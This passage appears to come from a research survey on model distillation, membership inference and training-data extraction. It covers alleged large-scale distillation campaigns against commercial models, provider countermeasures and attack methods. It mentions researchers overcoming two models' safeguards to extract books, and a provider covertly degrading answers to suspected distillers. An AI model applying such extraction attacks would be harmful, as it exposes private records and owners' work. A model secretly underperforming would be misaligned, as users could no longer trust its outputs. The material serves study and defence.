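The source in these tests is Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and the student is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The pool of questions comes from 12 public datasets that cover conversation, mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The standard number of queries is 1,000, and Liu and colleagues also test four of the methods with 100 and 10,000. They measure how well each student does on new tasks, how closely it matches the source, and how repetitive its text is.

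Of the ten defences, three try to detect extraction from the queries alone. Three alter the source's replies so that a student learns less from them, and three hide a signal in the replies that should carry over to a student trained on them, so that the source's owner can later identify the student. The tenth, DuFFin, leaves the replies unchanged and compares a suspect model's answers to a set of test questions with the source's own answers. Because the defences have different aims, Liu and colleagues don't combine them into one score. They also test whether a distiller can remove the hidden signals by paraphrasing the replies, or translating them into French and back, before training on them.

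No attack was best on every measure. As with classifiers, a student can be accurate without high fidelity to the source. The defences also worked better against some attacks than others, so an owner can't assume that a defence that stops one attack will stop the rest. Rewriting the replies could weaken the hidden signals, but it could also leave the student less capable and less like the source.

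The benchmark's scale limits what can be concluded from it about commercial copying. Its largest budget is 10,000 queries, while the biggest campaign described below allegedly ran to many millions. It also tests the defences on one pair of models, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and 7 billion weights, and the attacks on another.

None of its measures concerns the source's training records. The defences that hide a signal still matter to the privacy argument, because they work only if a student model absorbs a pattern that people reading the replies would not notice. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues showed that this can happen. They could detect that a model with open weights had trained on watermarked text, which carries a hidden statistical pattern, even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. The owner adds a watermark on purpose,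 so whether a student also picks up unplanned information, such as memorised records or hidden traits, is a separate question.

### Distillation of commercial models without permission

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over training on the replies of a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security.

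In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which many ordinary developers would exceed.

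Zhao and colleagues distinguish between copying a model's general behaviour and targeting a particular ability, and most of what Anthropic describes is targeted. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and agentic work, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. DeepSeek used its queries to obtain step-by-step reasoning, and in some it asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

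The alleged volumes had grown by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage. One operation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sought the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times the total for all three companies in February.

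The US government made its own accusations that month, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also argue that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data this way.

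The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. Even the oldest Claude model on it, Claude 3.7, came out a month after R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models later in 2025, so the agencies may have dated real activity loosely, but the list can't be right as written. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. They also describe MiniMax using Claude Code for its own programming, which is a normal use of a coding tool and does not by itself involve training a model.

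DeepSeek had responded to an earlier form of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model, like most others, had been trained on web pages, which can include text written by other AI systems.

### The evidence in provider logs

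A provider can see which accounts sent which prompts, when they sent them and what the model answered. It can use these records to establish that a group of accounts worked together and that their prompts look more like data collection than normal use. Anthropic lists very high volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive structure and subjects that are valuable for training as signs of data collection.

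Connecting the accounts to a company takes more inference. Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. These are strong kinds of evidence, but Anthropic holds the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them.

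A provider's logs record the replies it sent but not how they were used, so they can't show whether a company trained on the replies or used them to evaluate its own model, compare products or write software. The uncertainty is serious at smaller volumes, because a laboratory might produce 150,000 exchanges through testing alone. The case against MiniMax is stronger. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, compared the timing with the company's public plans, and saw nearly half the traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

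Logs also don't show how much the replies helped. Showing that distillation is the core of a company's strategy requires evidence about the company's other data, computing power and methods, and ideally a comparison of models trained with and without the replies. Suggestive timing and similar behaviour aren't enough, since student models often resemble a source simply because both learned from the same public text. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, published an article on this question in response to the February accusations.

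Testing the suspected student directly would help. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so anyone could run a test such as DuFFin, which checks whether a model descends from a particular source. But these tests can give false attributions, because the web now contains so much text from popular chatbots that a model could pick up traces of Claude or GPT without its developer ever querying either one.

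### Other people's conversations as training material

A distiller needs prompts that resemble real use, and the most realistic ones come from real people. According to ClawBeat's summary, some of the accused companies fed Claude conversations between users and the companies' own models. Others silently sent customers' requests to Claude, or bought transcripts from third parties that resell access to AI models. The summary names Xiaomi as having replayed users' conversations and coding sessions.

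Someone might ask a company's chatbot about a medical condition. If the company replays the conversation to Claude to get a better answer, Anthropic receives a description of that person's illness, although the person never chose to deal with Anthropic. The company then stores the question with Claude's answer and trains a student model on both. If the student memorises them and the company publishes its weights, strangers can try to extract them. If a reseller sells a transcript, it profits from the conversation of a customer who paid only for cheaper access to a model.

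The privacy argument for query access doesn't cover these people. Its first premise is that the source model's training records stay with their owner, which may well be true in all of these campaigns. But distillation turns the queries into new training records, which belong to a different group of people and end up with at least two companies.

Some of these accusations are easier to support than others. Anthropic can see replayed conversations in its own traffic, but evidence of a sale between a reseller and a distiller must come from outside its logs.

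OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July and sought the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored user conversations. A reasoning trace can still contain personal details, because the model reasons about whatever the user told it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, notes that the encrypted reasoning attached to a conversation can include private information that people can't see in the transcript. Someone who shares such a transcript may be sharing more than they realise.

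Academic researchers also use real conversations. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues takes questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million conversations from a public chatbot site. The site's operators obtained consent through its terms of use and tried to remove personal information before releasing the data. A company that secretly replays its customers' conversations provides neither safeguard.

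### Countermeasures and their costs

Providers mostly try to keep users from obtaining readable reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying this about reasoning tokens, so the figure doesn't show a similar fall in the final answers that distillers collect. It also excludes any distillation that Anthropic fails to detect. OpenAI instead measured the success rate of its own simulated attacks on protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation, which fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei.

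Anthropic defends against distillation partly by checking that callers have not changed earlier parts of a conversation. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the service gives callers that reasoning in encrypted form, and they send it back with each new message. Distillers often altered earlier parts of the conversation to get at the reasoning. The service now returns an error if anything before the reasoning has changed, unless the caller agrees to let the model continue without the reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since the end of August 2026 on several other models.

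These measures also burden honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages in a long conversation or change the available tools partway through, and Anthropic acknowledges that these are legitimate uses that may now need different code. A program that lets the service drop the reasoning can use significantly more tokens. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all, because a trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and a customer who can't read it may notice too late to prevent damage.

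A second defence is a classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. According to 许, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even at that rate, if only one request in 1,000 is a real attempt and the classifier catches every one, up to half of the requests it blocks are legitimate. The same arithmetic determines how far to believe a membership accusation. Since late September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, on the condition that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so some customers pay for legitimate requests that the service refused.

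Providers also ban accounts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI removes entire networks of linked accounts, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some within two hours of their first attempt. 许 adds that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and calls the lost revenue meaningful. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider earns more in the short run if it does nothing. Anthropic argues that one company's defences may achieve little if distillers can move to a competitor without them.

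The most contested countermeasure is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". They objected that hidden changes could distort evaluations of the model. Anthropic apologised and began sending suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a visible notice (WinBuzzer, 2026), although visible safeguards are easier for distillers to probe. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that US companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, essentially the practice Anthropic had abandoned.

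Researchers have tried to make such changes less harmful to ordinary readers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the source's choice of tokens so that a student learns less from its traces while the source keeps its performance. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues) rewrites the trace after the model produces it, and can also embed a signature that the owner can later look for in a student. Distillers may filter out altered text if they can recognise it, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) designs its alterations to be hard to detect. This strengthens the defence but worsens the problem for honest users, because a researcher studying the model's reasoning can't tell when the text is unreliable.

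Detecting a distillation campaign reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to analyse what they write, compare prompts across accounts and link accounts to one another. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. A provider monitors a hospital that sends patient data to its language model just as it monitors a distiller, and examining the hospital's queries is part of how it keeps its own weights and training records private.

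## Telling who was in the training data

A provider that monitors its customers to protect its training records assumes that a model's answers can expose those records. Membership inference is the most direct way to check this assumption. The simple attack described earlier, which labels every record with a loss below a single threshold as training data, does badly because some records are much easier than others. A model will usually have a low loss on a clear photograph of a dog whether or not it trained on that photograph. To infer membership from the loss, the attacker has to know what loss to expect on that particular record.

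### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, to supply that expectation. The attacker needs data similar to the source's training data and enough computing power to train many models like the source. The attack then has four steps:

1. Train comparison models on random samples of the data, so that half of them train on the record in question and half don't.
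2. Ask each comparison model for p, the probability it gives the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from the models that didn't.
4. Query the source on the record, compute the same score, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

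The probabilities cluster near 1, so a bell curve doesn't fit them. The attacker therefore converts them to scores that fit one fairly well, and then only has to estimate an average and a spread for each group.

Suppose the models that trained on a record score 6 on average and the others score 3, both with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the source scores 5.5. As probabilities, these scores are 99.75%, 95.3% and 99.6%. The height of a bell curve is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the average measured in spreads. The source is 0.5 from the first average and 2.5 from the second, so the ratio is

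e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

The answer is therefore about 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the record as from one that didn't. The probability that the record is a member also depends on how common members are among the tested records. It is 95% if half of them are members, but only 17% if one in a hundred is.

The gap between the two curves varies greatly from record to record. It can be wide for an odd photograph, but the curves for an ordinary one may nearly coincide, and then no attack based on this score can do much better than guessing. With the curves in the example, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% would set the cut-off at 6.09. The source's score of 5.5 is below that, so the attack would miss it, but it would catch 46% of models that had trained on the record.

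With 256 comparison models, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The best earlier attacks found 2.2% and 7.4%. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on every training photograph but only 60% of new ones, which helps explain why its members were easier to identify. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. An owner can monitor that ratio without running any attack, although it doesn't identify the individuals most at risk.

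The attacker can also use only the half of the comparison models that didn't train on the record. This offline version estimates how often such a model would score as high as the source did, which is 0.6% of the time in the example. It lets the attacker train all the comparison models before knowing whose record to test. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the offline attack found at most a fifth fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Both versions use the source's answers but not its weights.

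### Sources that return only a label

A service that returns only a label, such as "dog", doesn't give the probability that LiRA needs. The attacker can instead alter the photograph until the label changes. Models tend to be more confident about their training photographs, so those usually need larger alterations. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) used the size of the alteration in place of the model's confidence. The paper also tried a simpler test, which adds random noise to a photograph and checks how often the label stays the same. Measuring the alteration precisely can take thousands of queries for one photograph, which costs money and is easy for the service's owner to notice.

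Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, showed how to test whether a record was in the source's training data without sending that record to the source. In their transfer attack, the attacker sends the source other photographs of the same kind, trains a student on the hard labels it returns, and runs an ordinary loss attack on the student. The student never trains on the records being tested, but its loss tends to be lower on those that were in the source's training data.

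AUC measures an attack's success as the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. Against one overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, the transfer attack reached an AUC of 0.94. The simpler method of predicting that every photograph the source labelled correctly was a member reached 0.815.

Other attacks also use a distilled student. Jebreel and colleagues list two from 2022, one of which tracks a record's loss as the student trains. *GLiRA* (2024) adds distillation to LiRA.

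The transfer attack did much worse in a later comparison. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The table shows the highest share of its accusations that each attack got right while finding more than 1% of members.

| Attack | Queries to the source | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|
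| Transfer attack (student) | one per photograph used to train the student | 60.9% |
| Random noise | about 700 per record | 61.3% |
| Smallest alteration, HopSkipJump search | about 6,000 per record | 64.5% |
| Ordinary image changes, such as shifts | about 10 per record | 69.2% |
| Smallest alteration, QEBA search | about 6,000 per record | 71.4% |
| OSLO | 1 per record | 96.2% |

In OSLO, the attacker does most of the work before querying the source. They train models on similar data and alter a photograph just enough to fool models that never trained on it. They then send the altered photograph to the source once and, if the source still gives the right label, conclude that the original was in the training data. Like LiRA, OSLO sets a separate threshold for each record, which is why it does much better than attacks that use one threshold for all records.

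On CIFAR-100, *OSLO* found 6.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best of the other attacks found 0.3%. The test included only 1,000 non-members, so that rate means one false positive, and the exact share of members found is uncertain. Still, withholding probabilities makes the attack harder without making the training records safe. The attacker does, however, need plenty of similar data, which in this experiment meant as many photographs as the source had trained on.

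### Language models

A language model trains on a huge amount of text and may process most documents only once, so one document changes it very little. Many early attacks seemed to detect training documents anyway, but their tests often used documents from before the model's training cut-off as examples of training data and newer ones as examples of text it hadn't trained on. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the reported attacks on several such tests, because old and new documents differ in topic and style.

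Researchers could not tell whether membership inference attacks on language models failed because the attacks were weak or because there was little evidence of membership to find. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 comparison models so that they could run LiRA properly. Their models resembled GPT-2 and had between 10 million and 1 billion weights. When a model saw each text once, and the amount of text suited its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

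The attack worked better when the model had trained on the same texts more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over a full data set and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. The attack was also more accurate on the texts it scored highest. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But extracting even the easiest member text would have taken about 230,000 attempts, so identifying a text as a member did not give an attacker a practical way to make the model produce it.

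Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the order in which the model saw it. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with some documents replaced. The replacements came from 7,814 pairs of similar documents, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert. Apart from the replaced documents, the institute's own model had trained on identical data, so it was a better comparison model than any real attacker could have.

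Training on a document once had a measurable effect, but it was small and varied from document to document. In 85% of the pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted one gained more probability than its partner. With the ideal comparison model, the AUC was 0.767, and the attack found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised the share of members found to 8.8%. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, an attack that found 3.8% of them at that false-positive rate would be wrong about more than 99% of the documents it flagged.

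Some documents were much more exposed than average. When the attacker knew what kind of document each one was and set a separate threshold for each kind, the attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also made scientific papers easier to find. The attack found 6% of those inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although each of the last three figures rests on only about 100 pairs.

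Showing that a model trained on a collection of documents is also much easier than showing that it trained on a single one. With thirteen matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. A hospital's archive of notes is therefore easier to detect than any one patient's note, and a patient with many notes in the data is probably more exposed than a patient with one.

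An attacker needs good non-members for comparison, though. Training on many similar papers raised the probability of scientific papers the model never saw. This increase was larger than the additional gain from inserting a paper into the training data. An attacker who overlooked this could conclude that a paper was in the training data when only similar papers were. Fine-tuning the model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place.

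Attackers often have no comparison model. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, matching members and non-members by quality, date and vocabulary where possible. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, including one of the simplest, which compares a text's loss with how far ordinary file compression can shrink it. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. On the more closely matched pairs used by Banaei and colleagues, every attack without a comparison model scored within 0.07 of guessing.

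Most of these attacks need the model's probabilities for a text the attacker supplies, and those probabilities are usually unavailable. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) presents PETAL, an attack that needs only generated text. PETAL estimates the missing probabilities from how close in meaning the model's tokens are to those in the real document. On five open models, it matched attacks that use probabilities. Those attacks barely beat guessing when members and non-members are alike, so matching them is a modest achievement.

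Text alone poses a much greater risk to records used in fine-tuning, and the same paper reports that existing attacks on them are highly effective. Fine-tuning typically goes through a small dataset several times. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) also uses text alone, but tests whether the training data covered a particular person or other entity rather than one exact document. This is closer to what someone worried about privacy would want to know.

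### The limit on what a student can inherit

Records can influence a student through the source's weights and then its answers. Information theory sets a limit on such a chain, called the data processing inequality:

I(records; student) ≤ I(records; answers)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that the student can't contain more information about the source's records than the answers do. Anyone who has the answers could train the student and attack it, so any attack on the student can also be carried out using the answers.

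The limit applies only if everything else that goes into the student is unrelated to the source's records. If hospital B treated some of the same patients as hospital A, B's student could reveal more about them than A's answers do. Language-model students usually fail to meet this condition, because they have often trained on the same web pages as their source.

The limit can also be very high. A classifier with 65 classes gives about six bits per hard label, so 10,000 labels could carry up to 60,000 bits, while whether one person was in the training data is a single bit. The inequality means a student can't reveal more than the answers do, but only experiments can show whether it reveals little.

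### Testing the students

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether a student reveals which records its source was trained on, which the domain-adaptation papers had not tested. They divided each of four data sets into records for the source and separate records for the student, and trained the students on soft labels. The data sets were CIFAR-10, WikiText103 (encyclopedia text), Purchase100 (shopping records) and Texas100 (hospital records). For CIFAR-10, the researchers first removed 5,275 duplicate photographs, which left 30,000 for the source and 14,725 for the student.

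They adapted LiRA in two ways. In the first, the attacker trains comparison models like the source and applies the resulting curves to the student, assuming the student and source answer alike. In the second, the attacker trains comparison sources with and without each record, then distills a comparison student from each. This version accounts for what is lost in distillation, but the attacker has to know which inputs the student's owner sent to the source.

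Distillation reduced the average risk and the number of members that an attacker could identify at a low false-positive rate, but some records gained almost no protection. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 points on Purchase100 and 4 points on Texas100. Jagielski and colleagues found that even the most vulnerable records often gained only slightly. Records that were easy to identify from the source also tended to be easy to identify from the student.

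The student had never seen these records, so the information must have reached it through the source's answers to other inputs. To check, the researchers built an attack that uses only those answers. It can't query the source or the student about the record, so it has only what a user would have after storing the answers but before training a model.

For each record, they used 4,000 comparison models to find the student's inputs whose answers differed most depending on whether the source had trained on the record. They kept the ten most informative inputs, computed a likelihood ratio for each, as in LiRA, and multiplied the ratios. If ten independent answers each give a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of membership, the combined ratio is about 58.

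One of the records was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled as a bird. The attack used the source's answers to ten other photographs to judge whether the parrot was in the training data, and it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and training on the parrot made the source rate them as slightly more bird-like, but someone reading the ten answers would have no reason to connect them to a parrot.

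The attack depended on scoring each input by how strongly the source associated it with the record's class, "bird" in this case, rather than with the input's own class. With neither this score nor the selection of ten inputs, the attack did no better than guessing. Even with both, it found only 0.1% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The attack still matters because some individual records remained highly exposed, which was especially clear in the hospital data. The researchers did not run it on WikiText103 because of the cost.

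### Duplicates, poisoning and temperature

Jagielski and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to study what makes the leakage worse. When they put the near-duplicate photographs back, a source record became much easier to identify if the student's inputs included a near-copy of it. Hospital B's scans come from a different scanner and mostly different patients, so its student might leak less about A's patients than these students leaked about the source records, but nobody has tested this.

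An attacker who can tamper with the source's training data can also raise the risk. Adding mislabelled examples made chosen records easier to identify, both from the source itself and from its answers. Those records leaked through the answers about as much as other records that were equally exposed in the source.

Temperature had a smaller effect. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members that the attack on the student found to about a quarter, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and hardly changed the student's accuracy. The sharper soft labels carry less detail, but this protects the records only from an attacker who has just the student. An attacker who also has the scaled logits can undo the change by multiplying them by the temperature.

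The student's own training records had little protection. An attacker who didn't have the source and had to train substitutes for it could still identify up to 1% of the student's records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the hospital example, B would expose its own patients by publishing the student, regardless of what the student revealed about A's patients. Jagielski and colleagues recommend removing records that the source and student share, and protecting the source with a method such as differential privacy.

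### Why the student can be easier to attack

The attack on the student worked better than the attack on the stored answers, even though the student was made from those answers. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits only the best possible attack, and the attack on the answers was far from that. It used ten answers per record, treated them as independent, and could not query the record itself.

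Training combines all the source's answers into a student that an attacker can query on any input. Suppose a source's answers follow a straight line, with 5 for an input of 1 and 7 for an input of 2. A student that fits a line through those points will answer 9 for an input of 3. Neither of the source's answers was about 3, but together they determined the result. In the same way, a student trained on thousands of answers can reproduce how the source would treat the parrot.

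An attacker with the stored answers can always train a student too, so the inequality holds. An owner therefore can't judge the risk of a set of answers from one attack on the raw answers, because distillation may make the information usable.

### Students of language models

The evidence is less clear for language models. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that none of the distillation methods it tested fully protected the source's records. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 source-student pairs and found no consistent difference between source and student.

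That second result is weak evidence about distillation, because the researchers chose the attacks' thresholds at random within broad limits. For the older BERT models, they also took members and non-members from different kinds of text. One attack on a BERT student was right only 5.9% of the time, so the opposite guesses would have been right 94% of the time. An attack that is wrong so consistently is probably detecting the difference between the two kinds of text. For the newer Llama models, most results were close to 50%.

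Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested another way records can reach a student in *Leaky Students*. In some recent versions of on-policy distillation, the source's input includes a reference answer that the student's doesn't. For example, the source might be given a doctor's confidential notes on a case, while the student gets only the case description and learns from the source's token probabilities. The students in the study never trained on the reference answers as text, and an ordinary loss attack on those answers did barely better than guessing.

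The researchers then had each student write new replies and compared its probability for each token with the highest probability from eight comparison models. Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions and programming, this attack had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attacks. The members are records used during distillation, and the students saw the question from each one, so the result doesn't measure leakage from the source's own training set. It does show that keeping the sensitive part of a record out of the student's training text can fail to hide the record's use. The main attack requires token probabilities and knowledge of how the student was trained, but Lu and colleagues found that membership still leaked when the attacker could see only text.

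## Recovering text the source model memorised

Membership inference usually requires a copy of the record being tested, whereas training-data extraction recovers the text from the model's answers. If a hospital's model can reproduce a patient's note, someone who queries it could obtain that note without access to the hospital's records.

### When a match is evidence

A model can output a passage from its training data without having memorised it. The simplest case is a prompt that contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tested this with the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in that data. The model repeated passages from both sets equally often, so its success on the training passages was not evidence of memorisation.

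Published extraction methods can fail in the same way. One method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treats the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It succeeded on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it also succeeded with a remark a basketball player made during the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model's training ended.

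Short passages are weak evidence of memorisation because a good model can guess them. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 70%, it will produce a given 10-token continuation in 2.8% of attempts and a given 50-token continuation about twice in 100 million.

Cooper and colleagues therefore use a matched comparison. The researcher collects control passages that resemble the training passages in source, format and length but that the model can't have seen, usually because someone wrote them after its training ended. Both sets go through exactly the same extraction procedure, and each passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model will continue it word for word from its opening. A training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all the controls. To decide that, the researcher computes

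p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

and compares it with a false-positive rate fixed in advance. If 4 of 999 controls score as high as the training passage, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Had the passage been unseen text like the controls, it would have been equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it would have done this well only 0.5% of the time.

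The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, compares models that trained on a given record with models that didn't. A matched comparison instead compares different texts on the same model, which makes it practical for models that are too expensive to train repeatedly. Its weakness is that it depends on good controls. A control that quotes older material may contain training text, and some works have no close match. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as a control.

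The researchers ran the test on OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia articles. They took 5,000 training passages from articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, always took its most likely next token, and checked whether the continuation matched the article exactly.

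| Length of the continuation | Matches on training passages | False-positive rate set by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A study without controls would have reported an extraction rate of 7.54% for 10 tokens. The model's rate on text outside its training data was 1.84%, about 24% of that figure, although the test doesn't show which matches are false. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate came from a single control passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

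The 10-token test therefore finds ten times as many matches but gives weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison with exact probabilities instead of matches, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting that rate, they could show memorisation for 2.64% of the passages using 50-token continuations and 1.06% using 10-token ones.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum for claiming extraction. The essay criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that fine-tuned commercial models and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That study counted every run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. A model given such a summary can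 produce five consecutive words of the original without having memorised them. In 24 of the study's 243 results, reported coverage was 20% to 51% of a book, although no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, up to about 460 words long, as genuine and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning can expose a great deal of memorised text, but objects to the headline figure. Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training would have shown how much of that figure came from guesswork.

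Text can also pass the matched comparison and still be too improbable for an attacker to obtain. Cooper and colleagues compared books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with later books by the same authors. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the least likely passages that qualified had a probability of only about 10⁻²¹. A passage with probability p takes about 3/p attempts to appear with 95% certainty, so these passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 queries a second. With 100,000 queries, an attacker could reproduce 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and someone could produce it with a realistic number of queries, which is the relevant measure for a service that only answers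 queries.

### Books from commercial models

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output text from its training data. The longest string was just over 4,000 characters. Providers have since tried to prevent this. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four later models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Newer versions have replaced all four.

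The researchers saw only the models' text output, not token probabilities. They gave each model only the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They had to overcome the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before those models would continue the text.

Providers don't publish their training data, so the researchers could not check directly whether a book was in it and relied on the length of matching passages instead. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, joins runs separated by a few changed words, and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words. It then divides the number of matching words in the remaining blocks by the length of the book. For example, if an output contains runs of 60 and 55 words from the book with three altered words between them, they count as 115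 matching words. A run of 90 words on its own is discarded. The measure also ignores passages that appear out of order, so it tends to undercount.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

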